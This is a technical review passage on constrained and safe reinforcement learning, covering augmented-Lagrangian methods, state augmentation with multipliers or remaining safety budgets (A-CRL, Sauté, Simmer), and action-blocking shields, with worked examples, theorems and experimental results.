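Cheng and colleagues state that the quadratic term leaves the best policy unchanged, but their proof assumes that whenever λ is positive, every action of the best policy has an expected cost of exactly h. A limit on average cost doesn't require this. If half of all episodes start where the expected cost is 10 and half where it is 40, the average meets a limit of 25, but the quadratic term still penalises the episodes with the higher expected cost. ALGD may therefore enforce a stricter constraint than the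 average limit it starts from.

The experiments tested ALGD with ten seeds on navigation tasks, modified to speed up training, and on speed-limit tasks. ALGD met the cost limit on every task with competitive reward. On the Point robot's two button tasks and on HalfCheetah, several baselines earned fairly high rewards but substantially exceeded the limit. Compared directly with the ordinary Lagrangian, the augmented version had a steadier λ and reached the safety limit much sooner.

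ALGD needs a moderate ρ. On the easier button task with the Point robot, training was most stable with values between 0.5 and 2. Smaller values left reward and cost erratic, while larger ones concentrated the policy on a few actions, so the robot stopped exploring.

The added stability takes more computing time. Cheng and colleagues report that ALGD took nearly three times as long to train as SAC with a plain multiplier: 28.6 seconds against 10.5 on the navigation tasks, and 67.4 against 23.9 on the speed-limit tasks. Running the finished policy on the navigation tasks took 4.9 seconds against 2.8, although they describe the running times as comparable.

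Adding the quadratic term to ordinary SAC did not help consistently, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to SAC's single-peaked policy. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues also got limited results from SAC with a single augmented multiplier, but ALaM did well with the same kind of policy. So stable training probably doesn't require a diffusion model, though nobody has yet compared ALaM and ALGD on the same tasks.

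## A monitoring task that no fixed penalty weights solve

Damping, regression and quadratic penalties all help λ settle at the right value, but in some tasks the right λ doesn't lead to the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example small enough to solve by hand.

### Three regions and two weights

An agent moves between three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and at least a third in R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. From R0 it has to move to R1 or R2. From R1 or R2 it can stay where it is or return to R0.

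The best policy flips a fair coin to choose between the two permitted moves at every step. In the long run it spends a third of its time in each region. No policy that meets both requirements can spend more time in R0, because the requirements take up at least two thirds of the total.

The constraints here are minimums, so each λ rewards time in a region and rises when the agent spends too little time there. A step earns 1 in R0, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2, minus a constant (λ₁ + λ₂)/3 that doesn't affect the choice of policy. The last column of the table gives the highest average of this reward, which is the maximum of the Lagrangian.

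| λ₁, λ₂ | Best policy | Problem | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | alternate between R0 and another region | R1 and R2 share half the time, so at least one falls short | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | the same | the same | 0.35 |
| 2, 0.5 | stay in R1 | no time in R0 or R2 | 1.17 |
| 2, 2 | stay in R1, or stay in R2 | no time in R0 or the other region | 0.67 |
| 1, 1 | any policy | all policies tie | 0.33 |

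The coin-flipping policy is among the best only when both weights are 1. With those weights, every region is worth the same, so staying in R1 forever scores just as well. Even a designer who knew the right weights could not tell from them which of these policies the agent should follow.

The possible divisions of time between the regions form a four-sided shape. Its corners are the policies that stay in R1, stay in R2, alternate between R0 and R1, or alternate between R0 and R2. The weighted reward is linear in these time shares, so its maximum is at a corner, or along an edge if two corners tie. The coin-flipping policy lies inside the shape, where a linear function can reach its maximum only if it is constant over the whole shape.

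The toy problem used earlier to explain oscillation has the same property, since its Lagrangian equals 1 for every x when λ is 1.

### The right value without the right policy

This seems to contradict a theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). D(λ), the highest value the Lagrangian can reach at a given λ, is never below the best reward a feasible policy can earn. The duality gap is the difference between that reward and the lowest D(λ). The paper proves that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare.

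The proof represents each policy by its occupation measure, which is the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Reward and constraints are linear in these shares, and any mixture of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy. The constrained problem is therefore a linear programme when written in terms of occupation measures, even though it is not convex in the policy.

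For neural networks that can imitate any policy to within an error ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use are less flexible, since they output only the mean and sometimes the variance of an action. The theorem also assumes one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which uncertainty about the environment creates a gap.

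The monitoring task agrees with the theorem, since the lowest Lagrangian in the table is 1/3, which equals the largest share of time the agent can spend in R0. The theorem gives this value but not the policy that achieves it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the best feasible policies always maximise the Lagrangian at the right λ, but other policies may also maximise it.

Such ties are probably common. For any fixed λ, at least one non-random policy maximises the weighted reward, but constrained problems often need a random policy. When they do, the random policy has to tie with a non-random one that doesn't solve the problem.

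The 2019 paper says that primal-dual algorithms converge to the optimal solution, but its convergence theorem bounds only the Lagrangian's value. The same four researchers clearly distinguished the two claims in 2021.

### A bad policy at every stopping point

Suppose the program always finds an exact best policy for the current weights. After each round, it changes each λ by 0.5 times the shortfall in that region's share of time. If we ignore the few steps spent travelling between regions, training can fall into this loop:

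| Round | λ₁, λ₂ | Best policy | Time in R0, R1, R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93, 0.78 | alternate R0 and R1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 2 | 0.85, 0.95 | alternate R0 and R2 | ½, 0, ½ |
| 3 | 1.02, 0.87 | stay in R1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.68, 1.03 | stay in R2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 5 | 0.85, 0.70 | alternate R0 and R1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 6 | 0.77, 0.87 | alternate R0 and R2 | ½, 0, ½ |

After round 6, the weights return to their values in round 1. Over the whole loop, the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each region, as required. But each policy neglects R1 or R2 completely, so the program returns an infeasible policy whenever it stops. A better optimiser wouldn't help, because each policy is already optimal for its weights.

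Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw this switching in their run, which used the same step size and rounds of ten steps. When λ₁ rose above 1, the probability of staying in R1 jumped from 0 to 1. They also tested an ordinary primal-dual method, which takes one gradient step per round instead of finding the best policy. With this method, λ₁ passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000 because it had to relearn. Meanwhile, λ₁ kept growing, which made the temporary violations larger.

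Many convergence proofs avoid the problem because their guarantees apply only to a mixture of all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this requires storing every policy, and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice of policy. An agent that drew one of the six policies above and kept it would always break a requirement.

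Averaging the action probabilities doesn't work either. The averaged policy would stay in R1 or R2 with probability 1/6 at each step and spend only 27 per cent of its time in each. Drawing a new policy for every round would give the right time shares only if the rounds were long.

### Making λ an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a remedy called A-CRL, which keeps the switching and makes it part of the agent's behaviour. A-CRL is a form of state augmentation, in which the policy takes λ as an extra input.

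Training works as follows:

1. Sample a state and a set of weights λ.
2. Calculate the weighted reward r₀ + Σ λᵢ(rᵢ − cᵢ), where r₀ is the main reward, rᵢ is the quantity that constraint i governs, and cᵢ is its required average.
3. Use any reinforcement learning algorithm to train one policy π(s, λ) that maximises this reward for every λ.

Violations do not change λ during training. They do once the agent is deployed, when the network itself no longer changes:

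1. Start with every λᵢ at zero.
2. Run the policy for T₀ steps with λ fixed.
3. Apply the usual multiplier update to each λᵢ, based on how far the average of rᵢ fell short of cᵢ.
4. Return to step 2, for as long as the agent operates.

λ now acts as the agent's memory of past shortfalls, much as a remaining safety budget, another possible input, tracks accumulated cost. If the agent neglects R2, λ₂ rises until the policy sends it there. The switch is immediate because the network has already learned what to do at that λ.

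Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run averages meet every constraint with probability one, and that its expected average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum. Here η is the step size for λ. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Some policy meets every constraint with room to spare.
- No rᵢ ever differs from cᵢ by more than B.
- The average over T₀ steps is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average.

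In the monitoring task with η = 0.5, the error term is 0.14, because the proof requires B to bound the shortfalls of all constraints combined. Using B = 2/3 would give 0.11, which is already a third of the best possible time in R0. The six-round loop loses nothing, so the bound can be pessimistic. A smaller η tightens the bound but makes λ adjust more slowly.

The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because an agent that has just switched policies may begin the round far from the states the new policy usually visits. An appendix replaces this assumption with a sufficiently long T₀ and a technical condition on the Lagrangian, which adds another error term. The theorem also requires the policy to be optimal for every λ, but a trained network is only approximately optimal.

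### Four regions and a mobile network

In the main experiment, the agent must spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square area. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the policy for a million iterations and then ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps each. All 100 runs met all four requirements, mostly by a wide margin. The researchers updated λ after every step, which breaks the third assumption because a single step gives a poor estimate of a long-run average. The method can therefore work even when that assumption fails.

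This test is fairly easy because the requirements add up to only half of the agent's time. The main reward is also always zero, so the experiment shows that the method can satisfy constraints but not that it earns a good reward while doing so.

A recent application shows a drawback of the extra input. In *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026) trained a policy that switches off mobile network cells to save energy while limiting the share of users with poor service. In simulations with seven cells and 100 users, they compared this approach with specialised policies, each trained for a single limit of 3, 5 or 10 per cent. The specialised policies saved 21 to 32 per cent of the energy.

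When Ko and colleagues trained on values of λ between 0.4 and 15, savings were close to those of the specialised policies, but most of the five seeds could not reach the service levels for the 3 and 10 per cent limits. Widening the range to 0.1–50 let nearly all seeds reach them, but cut savings by 6.8 to 9.2 percentage points. With these wider values, only 28 per cent of training samples fell in the useful range of service levels.

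The solution, ATTUNE, samples service levels evenly and uses a table, updated during training, to convert each level into a λ. A single ATTUNE policy came within 0.4 percentage points of the specialised policies' average savings at all three limits. The extra input therefore reduces savings only slightly if training concentrates on the values of λ that the agent will need.

### Constraints that hold only in the long run

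A-CRL satisfies its constraints on average over time, but can violate them at individual moments. This is acceptable for patrolling regions, but not for constraints that must hold in every state, such as a robot arm's torque limit. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) therefore applies the method only to constraints on averages. The paper uses it to manage electricity demand with up to 1,000 agents, which exchange values with their neighbours to agree on a shared λ. Without this exchange, the agents stayed within the grid's capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely.

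The 2021 theorem describes long-run behaviour but doesn't specify how long that takes. Ko and colleagues give a bound for finite periods, which applies while λ stays off its upper and lower limits. If λ can vary a hundredfold, then with their step size of 0.5 the average is at most 31 per cent off target after 30 updates and at most 3 per cent off after 300. In their simulations under fixed conditions, λ took two to nine daily cycles to adjust at the start.

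If the target is unreachable, λ stays at one of its limits and the error persists. Ko and colleagues treat this as a sign that the policy may need retraining.

### Making the last policy converge

Other researchers want training to end with a single good policy that needs no further updates to λ, a property called last-iterate convergence. Lu and colleagues achieve it by adding a small bonus, weighted by τ, for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The bonus breaks ties, so each λ has exactly one best policy.

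In the monitoring task, the bonus would select the coin-flipping policy at weights of 1, because that policy is the most random. The policy happens to be exactly right for this task. If the agent had to spend 40 per cent of its time in each of R1 and R2, the weights would have to settle slightly above 1.

Lu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a choice between two options. The first earns a reward of 1, and the second earns nothing but must make up at least 70 per cent of choices. Without the bonus, the best policy always picks the first option when λ is below 1 and always picks the second when λ is above 1. With τ = 0.01, the policy picks the second option the required 70 per cent of the time when λ is about 1.0085. λ has to be set very precisely, because that share is 50 per cent at λ = 1 and 88 per cent at λ = 1.02. A larger τ makes the policy less sensitive to λ, but gives up more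 reward for randomness.

The algorithm alternates one policy update with one λ update, and pulls λ slightly towards zero for stability. At the end it freezes λ and improves the policy a little further. In the two-option test, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating while this one settled. According to the update formula, the pull on λ makes the final share about 69 per cent instead of 70.

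Lu and colleagues prove that the number of policy updates needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. If the program solves for the best policy almost exactly before each change in λ, the total grows as 1/ε², and halving the error takes four times as many. Unlike most earlier proofs, theirs doesn't require every state to be a possible starting point.

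In their larger tests, on grid worlds with 21 and 25 states, the method converged without oscillating. The theory covers policies stored as tables and a simple class built on fixed features, but not deep networks, and Lu and colleagues leave large control tasks to future work. The average over the last rounds of training may look good even if the final policy never visits R2, so anyone who trains a robot with a primal-dual method should test the exact policy they plan to deploy.

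## Adding the remaining safety budget to the agent's input

A-CRL gives its policy λ as an input and meets its constraints on average over a long run. To keep every episode within a limit, the agent's input must include how much of that limit is left. *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"; Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the policy this number, the remaining safety budget, and drops λ altogether.

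In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues illustrate the need for this input with a robot that can take either of two safe paths through a hazard. The paths cross partway. Suppose the limit is 25 hazard steps. The green path uses 20 before the crossing and 5 after it, while the blue path uses 5 before and 20 after. A robot that switches from green to blue at the crossing therefore uses 40. An ordinary policy receives only the robot's surroundings as input, so at the crossing it can't distinguish which path the robot took unless the remaining budget is added to that input.

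### An episode with a budget of 3

At the start of an episode, the budget z equals the cost limit d. After each step, the program subtracts that step's cost c:

z ← z − c

The policy receives z along with the usual state. While z is zero or more, the agent gets its ordinary reward. Once z is negative, the agent gets −n at every step instead, where n is a large number that the designer chooses. This is what happens with a budget of 3 and step costs of 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1:

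| Step | Budget before | Cost | Budget after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | ordinary |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | ordinary |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | ordinary |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ordinary |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | ordinary |
| 6 | −1 | any | −1 or less | −n |

Step 4 uses up the budget, which is still safe, and step 5 exceeds it. The original formula checks the budget at the start of each step, so the penalty begins at step 6, and an episode that ended after step 5 would not be penalized. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) closes this gap by restating the rule so that the check comes after each step. Costs are never negative, so the budget can't recover, and the penalty continues until the episode ends.

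All of this happens in a wrapper around the environment. The learning algorithm stays the same, so a designer can use Sauté with PPO, TRPO, SAC or almost any other method. Sauté adds only one setting, n, and has no multiplier that could oscillate or controller to tune.

### The infinite penalty behind the guarantee

Sootla and colleagues prove three theorems. The first is that, in an environment without randomness, the best policy under an infinite penalty also solves the original constrained problem and its Lagrangian version.

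The second theorem allows randomness and a finite penalty n. It shows that ordinary value functions still work and that the best policy needs only the current state and the remaining budget, not the whole history. As n grows, the best achievable values converge to those under an infinite penalty. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transitions that vary continuously with the state and action. Strictly speaking, a hazard cost that jumps from 0 to 1 breaks the last condition, because the remaining budget then changes abruptly at the hazard's edge.

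The third theorem contains the safety guarantee. If the infinite-penalty problem has a best policy whose expected loss is finite, that policy stays within the budget with probability one, because any chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected loss infinite.

Training requires a finite penalty, and under any finite penalty n, some risks are small enough for the agent to gain by taking them. Suppose a shortcut gains 5 units of reward but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overspending the budget with ten steps left. If the agent is penalized n for each of those steps, the expected penalty is 0.01n, so it avoids the shortcut only if n is above 500. If the chance is one in a million, n has to be above 500,000. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that they can solve the infinite-penalty problem only approximately, and that in some settings even a large n may not give a close approximation.

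A limit on average cost is easier to enforce in this respect. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the penalty in P3O, one of the methods compared with ALaM, is exact once its weight is a large enough finite value.

The guarantee also fails if the agent can start in a state from which no policy can keep it safe. Safety Gym's random layouts may include such states, so Sootla and colleagues fixed the hazard's position in their version.

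### Average limits that hide unsafe episodes

The 2022 experiments used five seeds and tested each policy on 100 episodes, or 25 for one slow method. On a task where a pendulum had to swing up to vertical with a budget of 30, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within the budget in every test episode. The Lagrangian versions and CPO all exceeded it in some episodes. Five hundred episodes without a violation are good evidence that the violation rate is low, but not that it is zero. A method that exceeded the budget in one of every 200 episodes on average would still have about an 8 per cent chance of staying within it in all 500.

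Sootla and colleagues designed a second task, the double pendulum, to show what a limit on average cost can hide. The agent balances two jointed poles for up to 200 steps. The safety cost depends on the angle of the first pole. It peaks at 1 when the pole leans 25 degrees to one side and falls to zero 50 degrees to either side of that angle. An upright pole therefore incurs a safety cost of 0.5 per step. A budget of 40 is used up after 80 upright steps, so staying within it conflicts directly with keeping the pole upright for all 200.

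A policy could meet an average limit of 40 by keeping the pole upright for all 200 steps in 40 per cent of episodes, at a cost of 100 each, and letting it fall almost immediately in the rest. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO learned something similar, favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost met the limit, but the cost varied widely between episodes, and some episodes looked like those of plain TRPO, which ignores safety. TRPO with Sauté had the best overall results.

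The problem is just as visible in Safety Gym. In this version of the Point robot's goal task, a large hazard lies near the goal and the budget is 20. The table gives costs per episode from the training data:

| Method | Average | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TRPO | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
| CPO | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| PID | 18.2 | 52 | 60 |
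| TRPO with Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Every method met the limit on average, but all except Sauté had a cost of 52 or more in at least one episode in ten. The comparison is a little unfair to the other methods because Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly plain TRPO's average cost, so meeting a limit on the average required almost no change in behavior.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires provide a better test, because the limit did restrict the agent in their experiment. On Car's level-1 Goal task with a limit of 25, a policy trained to meet the limit on average had a mean cost of 24.4. It exceeded the limit in 36 per cent of episodes, and the average cost of those episodes was 46. They then changed the constraint to count only cost above 25, so that low-cost episodes could no longer offset high-cost ones. The share of episodes over the limit fell to 9 per cent, and their average cost fell to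 31. Reward fell only from 34.0 to 33.3, so the violations hidden by the average had added very little reward in this task.

### Removing the input or the penalty

Sootla and colleagues removed each of Sauté's two components in turn: the remaining budget in the agent's input and the penalty for exceeding it. Without the penalty, TRPO on the double pendulum behaved like plain TRPO, as expected, because the agent received its remaining budget as input but lost no reward for exceeding it.

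Without the budget input, the agent became too cautious because it still faced the penalty but couldn't observe how close the penalty was. It left much of the budget unused and did much worse at the task. On the single pendulum, removing the input did little harm. Every test episode started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given time was about the same across episodes, and the policy didn't need it as an input. Sootla and colleagues warn that this makes the input's effect easy to overlook.

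The input also lets a designer change the limit after training, simply by starting the episode with a different z. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from some outlier episodes. Training on random budgets between 5 and 100 gave better safety on both. ("Outlier" here means an episode far from the bulk of the results, which need not be over the limit.)

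This flexibility can make a policy exceed its limit more often, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires found with their method, UCP. UCP also gives the policy a running cost total, but it keeps reward and cost separate, estimates the whole distribution of future cost, and uses a multiplier to penalise the expected excess. One UCP policy trained on random budgets from 0 to 30 exceeded a limit of 25 in 9 per cent of episodes. A version trained only for that limit exceeded it in 0.7 per cent, but its reward was 30.1 instead of 33.3.

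Performance can also depend on whether the budget discounts later costs. The theory behind Sauté discounts them by a factor of γ per step, so the update becomes z ← (z − c)/γ. With γ = 0.99, repeated division magnifies a cost by a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 in all their Sauté experiments. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that a discounted total did substantially worse in UCP than an undiscounted one, probably because it matched the real limit less closely and gave the agent a wider range of values to learn.

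Other methods use a budget to restrict actions directly. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which actions count as safe depends on the remaining budget, and ProSh combines a risk budget with a shield.

### When the penalty is too large

The theory favours the largest possible n, but training does not. On the double pendulum with a budget of 40, Sootla and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100,000:

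| Penalty n | Average task return | Average cost | 95th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| 10 | 71.7 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.0 | 38.1 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

Raising the per-step penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers in safety cost. At 10,000 and 100,000, more outliers appeared in both safety cost and task performance. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, because the ordinary reward per step is at most about 1. With n = 100,000, an agent that exceeds its safety budget 50 steps before the end collects a total penalty of 5 million, while a good episode earns about 80. A value network that has to fit both numbers can easily fail to represent the small differences that matter for the task.

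The effect is modest. The averages barely change, and the 95th percentile of cost stays below 40 throughout. Even n = 0 works fairly well, because it still takes away the agent's positive reward after it exceeds the safety budget. So Sauté is not very sensitive to n on this task, at least from 100 to 1,000. But a designer can't approach the theoretical guarantee by making n ever larger.

Another problem is that the penalty is −n per step whether the agent has overspent by 1 or by 100, so an agent that has already overspent has no reason to limit further damage. Moghimi and Ávila Pires add that such violations may teach the agent little about how to improve. They describe a 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues that makes the penalty proportional to the cost. However, it penalizes the whole episode's accumulated cost when the agent crosses the limit, which creates a sharp jump that the value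 network has to learn.

In Safety Gym, a few test episodes with Sauté still broke the limit. In a few others, the robot favored safety over the task so strongly that the average return fell, although most episodes had returns as high as with TRPO-Lagrangian. Good summary statistics can also hide violations. In the Car robot's training data, the 99th percentile of cost was zero and the average was 0.22, so at most one episode in 100 had any cost, and those episodes must have averaged at least 22, over the budget of 20.

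Every additional constraint adds another budget to the policy's input. Sootla and colleagues expected larger inputs to slow learning, but did not test several constraints at once. UCP's results are encouraging. On Car's level-2 Goal task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave the policy separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases. With each budget set to 15, the robot earned a reward of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, while the single-budget version earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. But three budgets are still few, and each also needed its own cost network and multiplier.

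Sauté's most serious limitation is that it doesn't prevent safety violations during training, because the agent learns to respect its safety budget by overspending it and receiving the penalty.

### Simmer's gradual budget

Sootla and colleagues addressed this in their second paper with a method called Simmer. They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets usually had smaller bursts of cost early in training, so Simmer starts with a small budget and raises it in stages to the target.

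A fixed schedule can't respond if the agent starts to exceed its budget, so two versions of Simmer adjust the budget after each round of training. PI Simmer uses a controller with proportional and integral terms, which compares the cost with the budget planned for that stage and tightens the actual budget if the cost is too high. Q Simmer replaces the controller with a small learning program that can lower, keep or raise the budget. When the agent is clearly over budget, the program earns 2 points for lowering the budget and loses a point for raising it. When the agent is far below budget, the scores favour raising it.

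On the pendulum task, both versions broke the limit in far fewer training episodes than Sauté with a constant budget. PI Simmer did better, but it relied on a schedule the researchers planned in advance. Neither version prevented an initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues consider unavoidable unless the agent knows something about its environment beforehand.

They also applied the idea to limits on average cost in Safety Gym, adding the budget input to a PID-controlled multiplier and raising the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The table compares this with PID alone. It gives the cost rate per 100 steps, so the final limit of 25 corresponds to a target of 2.5.

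| Task | Reward, Simmer | Reward, PID | Cost rate, Simmer | Cost rate, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 25.2 | 26.2 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| Point, buttons | 10.4 | 10.5 | 1.83 | 2.56 |
| Point, push | 10.3 | 10.5 | 1.77 | 2.28 |
| Car, goal | 24.0 | 27.5 | 1.78 | 2.55 |
| Car, buttons | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.81 | 2.55 |
| Car, push | 8.0 | 6.7 | 1.44 | 2.01 |

Simmer cut unsafe steps during training by 22 to 30 per cent, with a clear loss of reward only on Car's Goal task. Most of the reduction probably comes from the stricter early limits. If the four stages were equally long, the average limit was 17.5 per 1,000 steps, or 1.75 per 100, almost exactly the rate of unsafe steps on most of the tasks. The reduction is still useful, but a simple schedule was enough to achieve it. Learning is slower, because the agent effectively learns a series of policies, one for each budget.

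The PID column shows a reward of 26.2 at a cost of 25.6 on Point's Goal task, while later comparisons found a reward of only 6 to 11. Sootla and colleagues had tuned the gains for each task, and their best proportional gain for plain PID ranged from 0.05 on Car's Goal task to 5 on Point's button task.

Simmer adds its own settings to tune. A large integral gain in PI Simmer made the budget change aggressively and later left the controller stuck at its maximum adjustment, unable to respond to violations. Q Simmer could alternate between two neighbouring budgets. These adaptive versions were tested only on simple tasks and have no proof of safety.

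### A reward that stays fixed

The evidence for Sauté and Simmer is mainly experimental, but a theoretical result from September 2026 helps explain why a budget-like input can make learning easier. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study an agent that runs continuously and must meet a limit on its long-run average.

In a Lagrangian method, every change in λ changes the reward r − λc, so value estimates from earlier rounds become outdated. If the agent instead receives its accumulated violation z as an input, the reward for a given state, z and action stays the same throughout training. The program also computes each change in z exactly, so adding z leaves nothing new to learn about the environment.

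Here z rises when the agent exceeds the permitted average and falls when it is safer than required. If z′ is the total after the step, the agent learns from

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where Φ is a Huber function, which curves upwards at first and then becomes a straight line:

| Accumulated violation | Φ(z) |
|---|---|
| z ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 0 < z ≤ W | Λz²/(2W) |
| z > W | Λ(z − W/2) |

The slope of Φ is the added penalty for one more unit of violation. It rises from 0 to Λ and then stays constant. With Λ = 4 and W = 100, one more unit adds about 2 to the penalty at z = 50 and exactly 4 anywhere above z = 100. The slope grows with past violations, much like λ under integral control, but the agent can observe it and plan for how its actions will change it.

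Capping the penalty rate at Λ keeps the reward at each step bounded, which the proof needs. Sauté's infinite penalty and an ordinary quadratic penalty don't keep it bounded. Yu and colleagues set Λ to twice an upper bound on the correct multiplier, so the rate can always rise high enough to discourage violations. Over a whole run, the Φ terms cancel except for the last one, leaving the total ordinary reward minus Φ of the final violation. To score well, an agent must therefore get good reward without building up a large violation.

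The theorem bounds both the regret, which is the total reward lost over T steps compared with the best policy that meets the limit, and the total violation over the same steps. Under the same assumptions about the environment, earlier algorithms with practical running times guaranteed that both grow no faster than about T^(2/3). The new algorithm guarantees √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, although the real bounds also include large constants. One earlier algorithm achieved √T, but it has to solve an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

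The algorithm is efficient in the theoretical sense, but its running time grows as T^2.5, so ten times as many steps take about 316 times as long. Yu and colleagues tested it on a problem with eight states and two actions, in ten runs of 32,000 steps each. Regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps, and both were lower than with the group's earlier method, which uses a changing multiplier. They also varied the exploration bonus from a tenth of its normal size to ten times its normal size. Their algorithm kept regret and violation under control at the normal size and below, while every competitor failed at one or more sizes.

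The proof applies to problems small enough to list every state and action in a table, with known rewards and costs. When Yu and colleagues considered extending it to larger problems by replacing the table with a linear model, the guarantee fell back to T^(2/3). The proof doesn't cover neural networks. Their measure of accumulated violation also lets safe periods offset unsafe ones, so the algorithm, unlike Sauté, doesn't aim to keep each episode within a limit.

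## Shields that block actions in grid worlds

Unlike Sauté, a shield can prevent violations from the first step of training, because a program identifies dangerous actions before the agent tries them. The program needs a model of how the world behaves, and many shield failures come from that model.

### A water tank with a slow valve

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) added shields to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The agent learns to operate the valve to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

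A shield that only blocked actions causing an immediate overflow would act too late. If the agent opens the valve when the tank holds 94 litres, up to 6 more can flow in before the valve may close again, which fills the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses the valve setting and an opponent chooses the worst flows that the model permits. A program searches the game's 602 states for those from which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent does, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of them. The shield therefore never lets the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

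Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this shield prevents every violation as long as the real tank behaves as the model permits, and that it blocks an action only if the action could be dangerous in some world that fits the model. The model can be coarse, since it needs only the range of possible flows and not their probabilities. But if a pipe bursts and the flows leave that range, the game moves to a state where every action counts as safe, and the shield stops blocking anything.

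### From "never" to "rarely"

On a slippery floor, almost any step near a hazard carries some risk, so a shield that blocks every risky action may leave the agent with few choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a probabilistic model to compare each action's risk with that of the safest action available. At δ = 0.5, for example, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest. Shielded agents learned the arcade game PAC-MAN and a warehouse task in far fewer episodes than unshielded ones. But if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any.

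TempestPy, a Python library that Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, uses a fixed threshold. The user supplies a model, a formal safety rule such as "do not reach an unsafe state within 15 steps", and the highest acceptable risk. The program then computes a risk for every action a in every state s:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′. P is the probability of reaching s′, and R is the probability of breaking the rule from s′ if the agent then acts as safely as possible.

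Before the agent chooses, a pre-shield removes every action whose risk is above the threshold. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is too risky, for example with braking or the safest alternative. Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. Post-shields work with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training, but replacing actions can bias what the agent learns.

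When the shield replaces an unsafe action, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the agent for the action it proposed or assigning that action the reward from the replacement. With either method, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### A path beside lava

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a short path beside lava or by a detour, and a shield blocks any path with a risk above 0.05. With a correct model, the short path has a risk of 0.10 and the detour has a risk of 0.02, so the shield blocks the short path and allows the detour.

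Now suppose the designer measured how often the robot slips on a dry day, and the model understates the real slip rate:

| Route | Risk in the model | Real risk | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path, correct model | 0.10 | 0.10 | block |
| Short path, wrong slip rate | 0.04 | 0.10 | allow |
| Detour | 0.02 | 0.02 | allow |

The shield now permits an action with twice the acceptable risk. If the short path earns more reward, the agent will learn to take it, and about 100 of every 1,000 trips will end in lava instead of 20. The shield gives no warning because it correctly calculates the risk from a model that is wrong.

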